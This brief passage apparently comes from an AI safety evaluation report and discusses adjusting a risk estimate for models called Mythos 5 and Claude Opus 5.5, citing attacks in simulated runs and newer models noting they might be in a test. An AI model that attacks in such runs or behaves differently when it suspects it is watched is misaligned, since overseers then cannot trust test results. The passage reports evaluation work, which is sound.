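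This change applies to Mythos 5 and similarly trained models. The researcher should raise the estimate much less for newer models, because Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 simulated runs. The estimate should not fall to zero, though, because the newer models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test.
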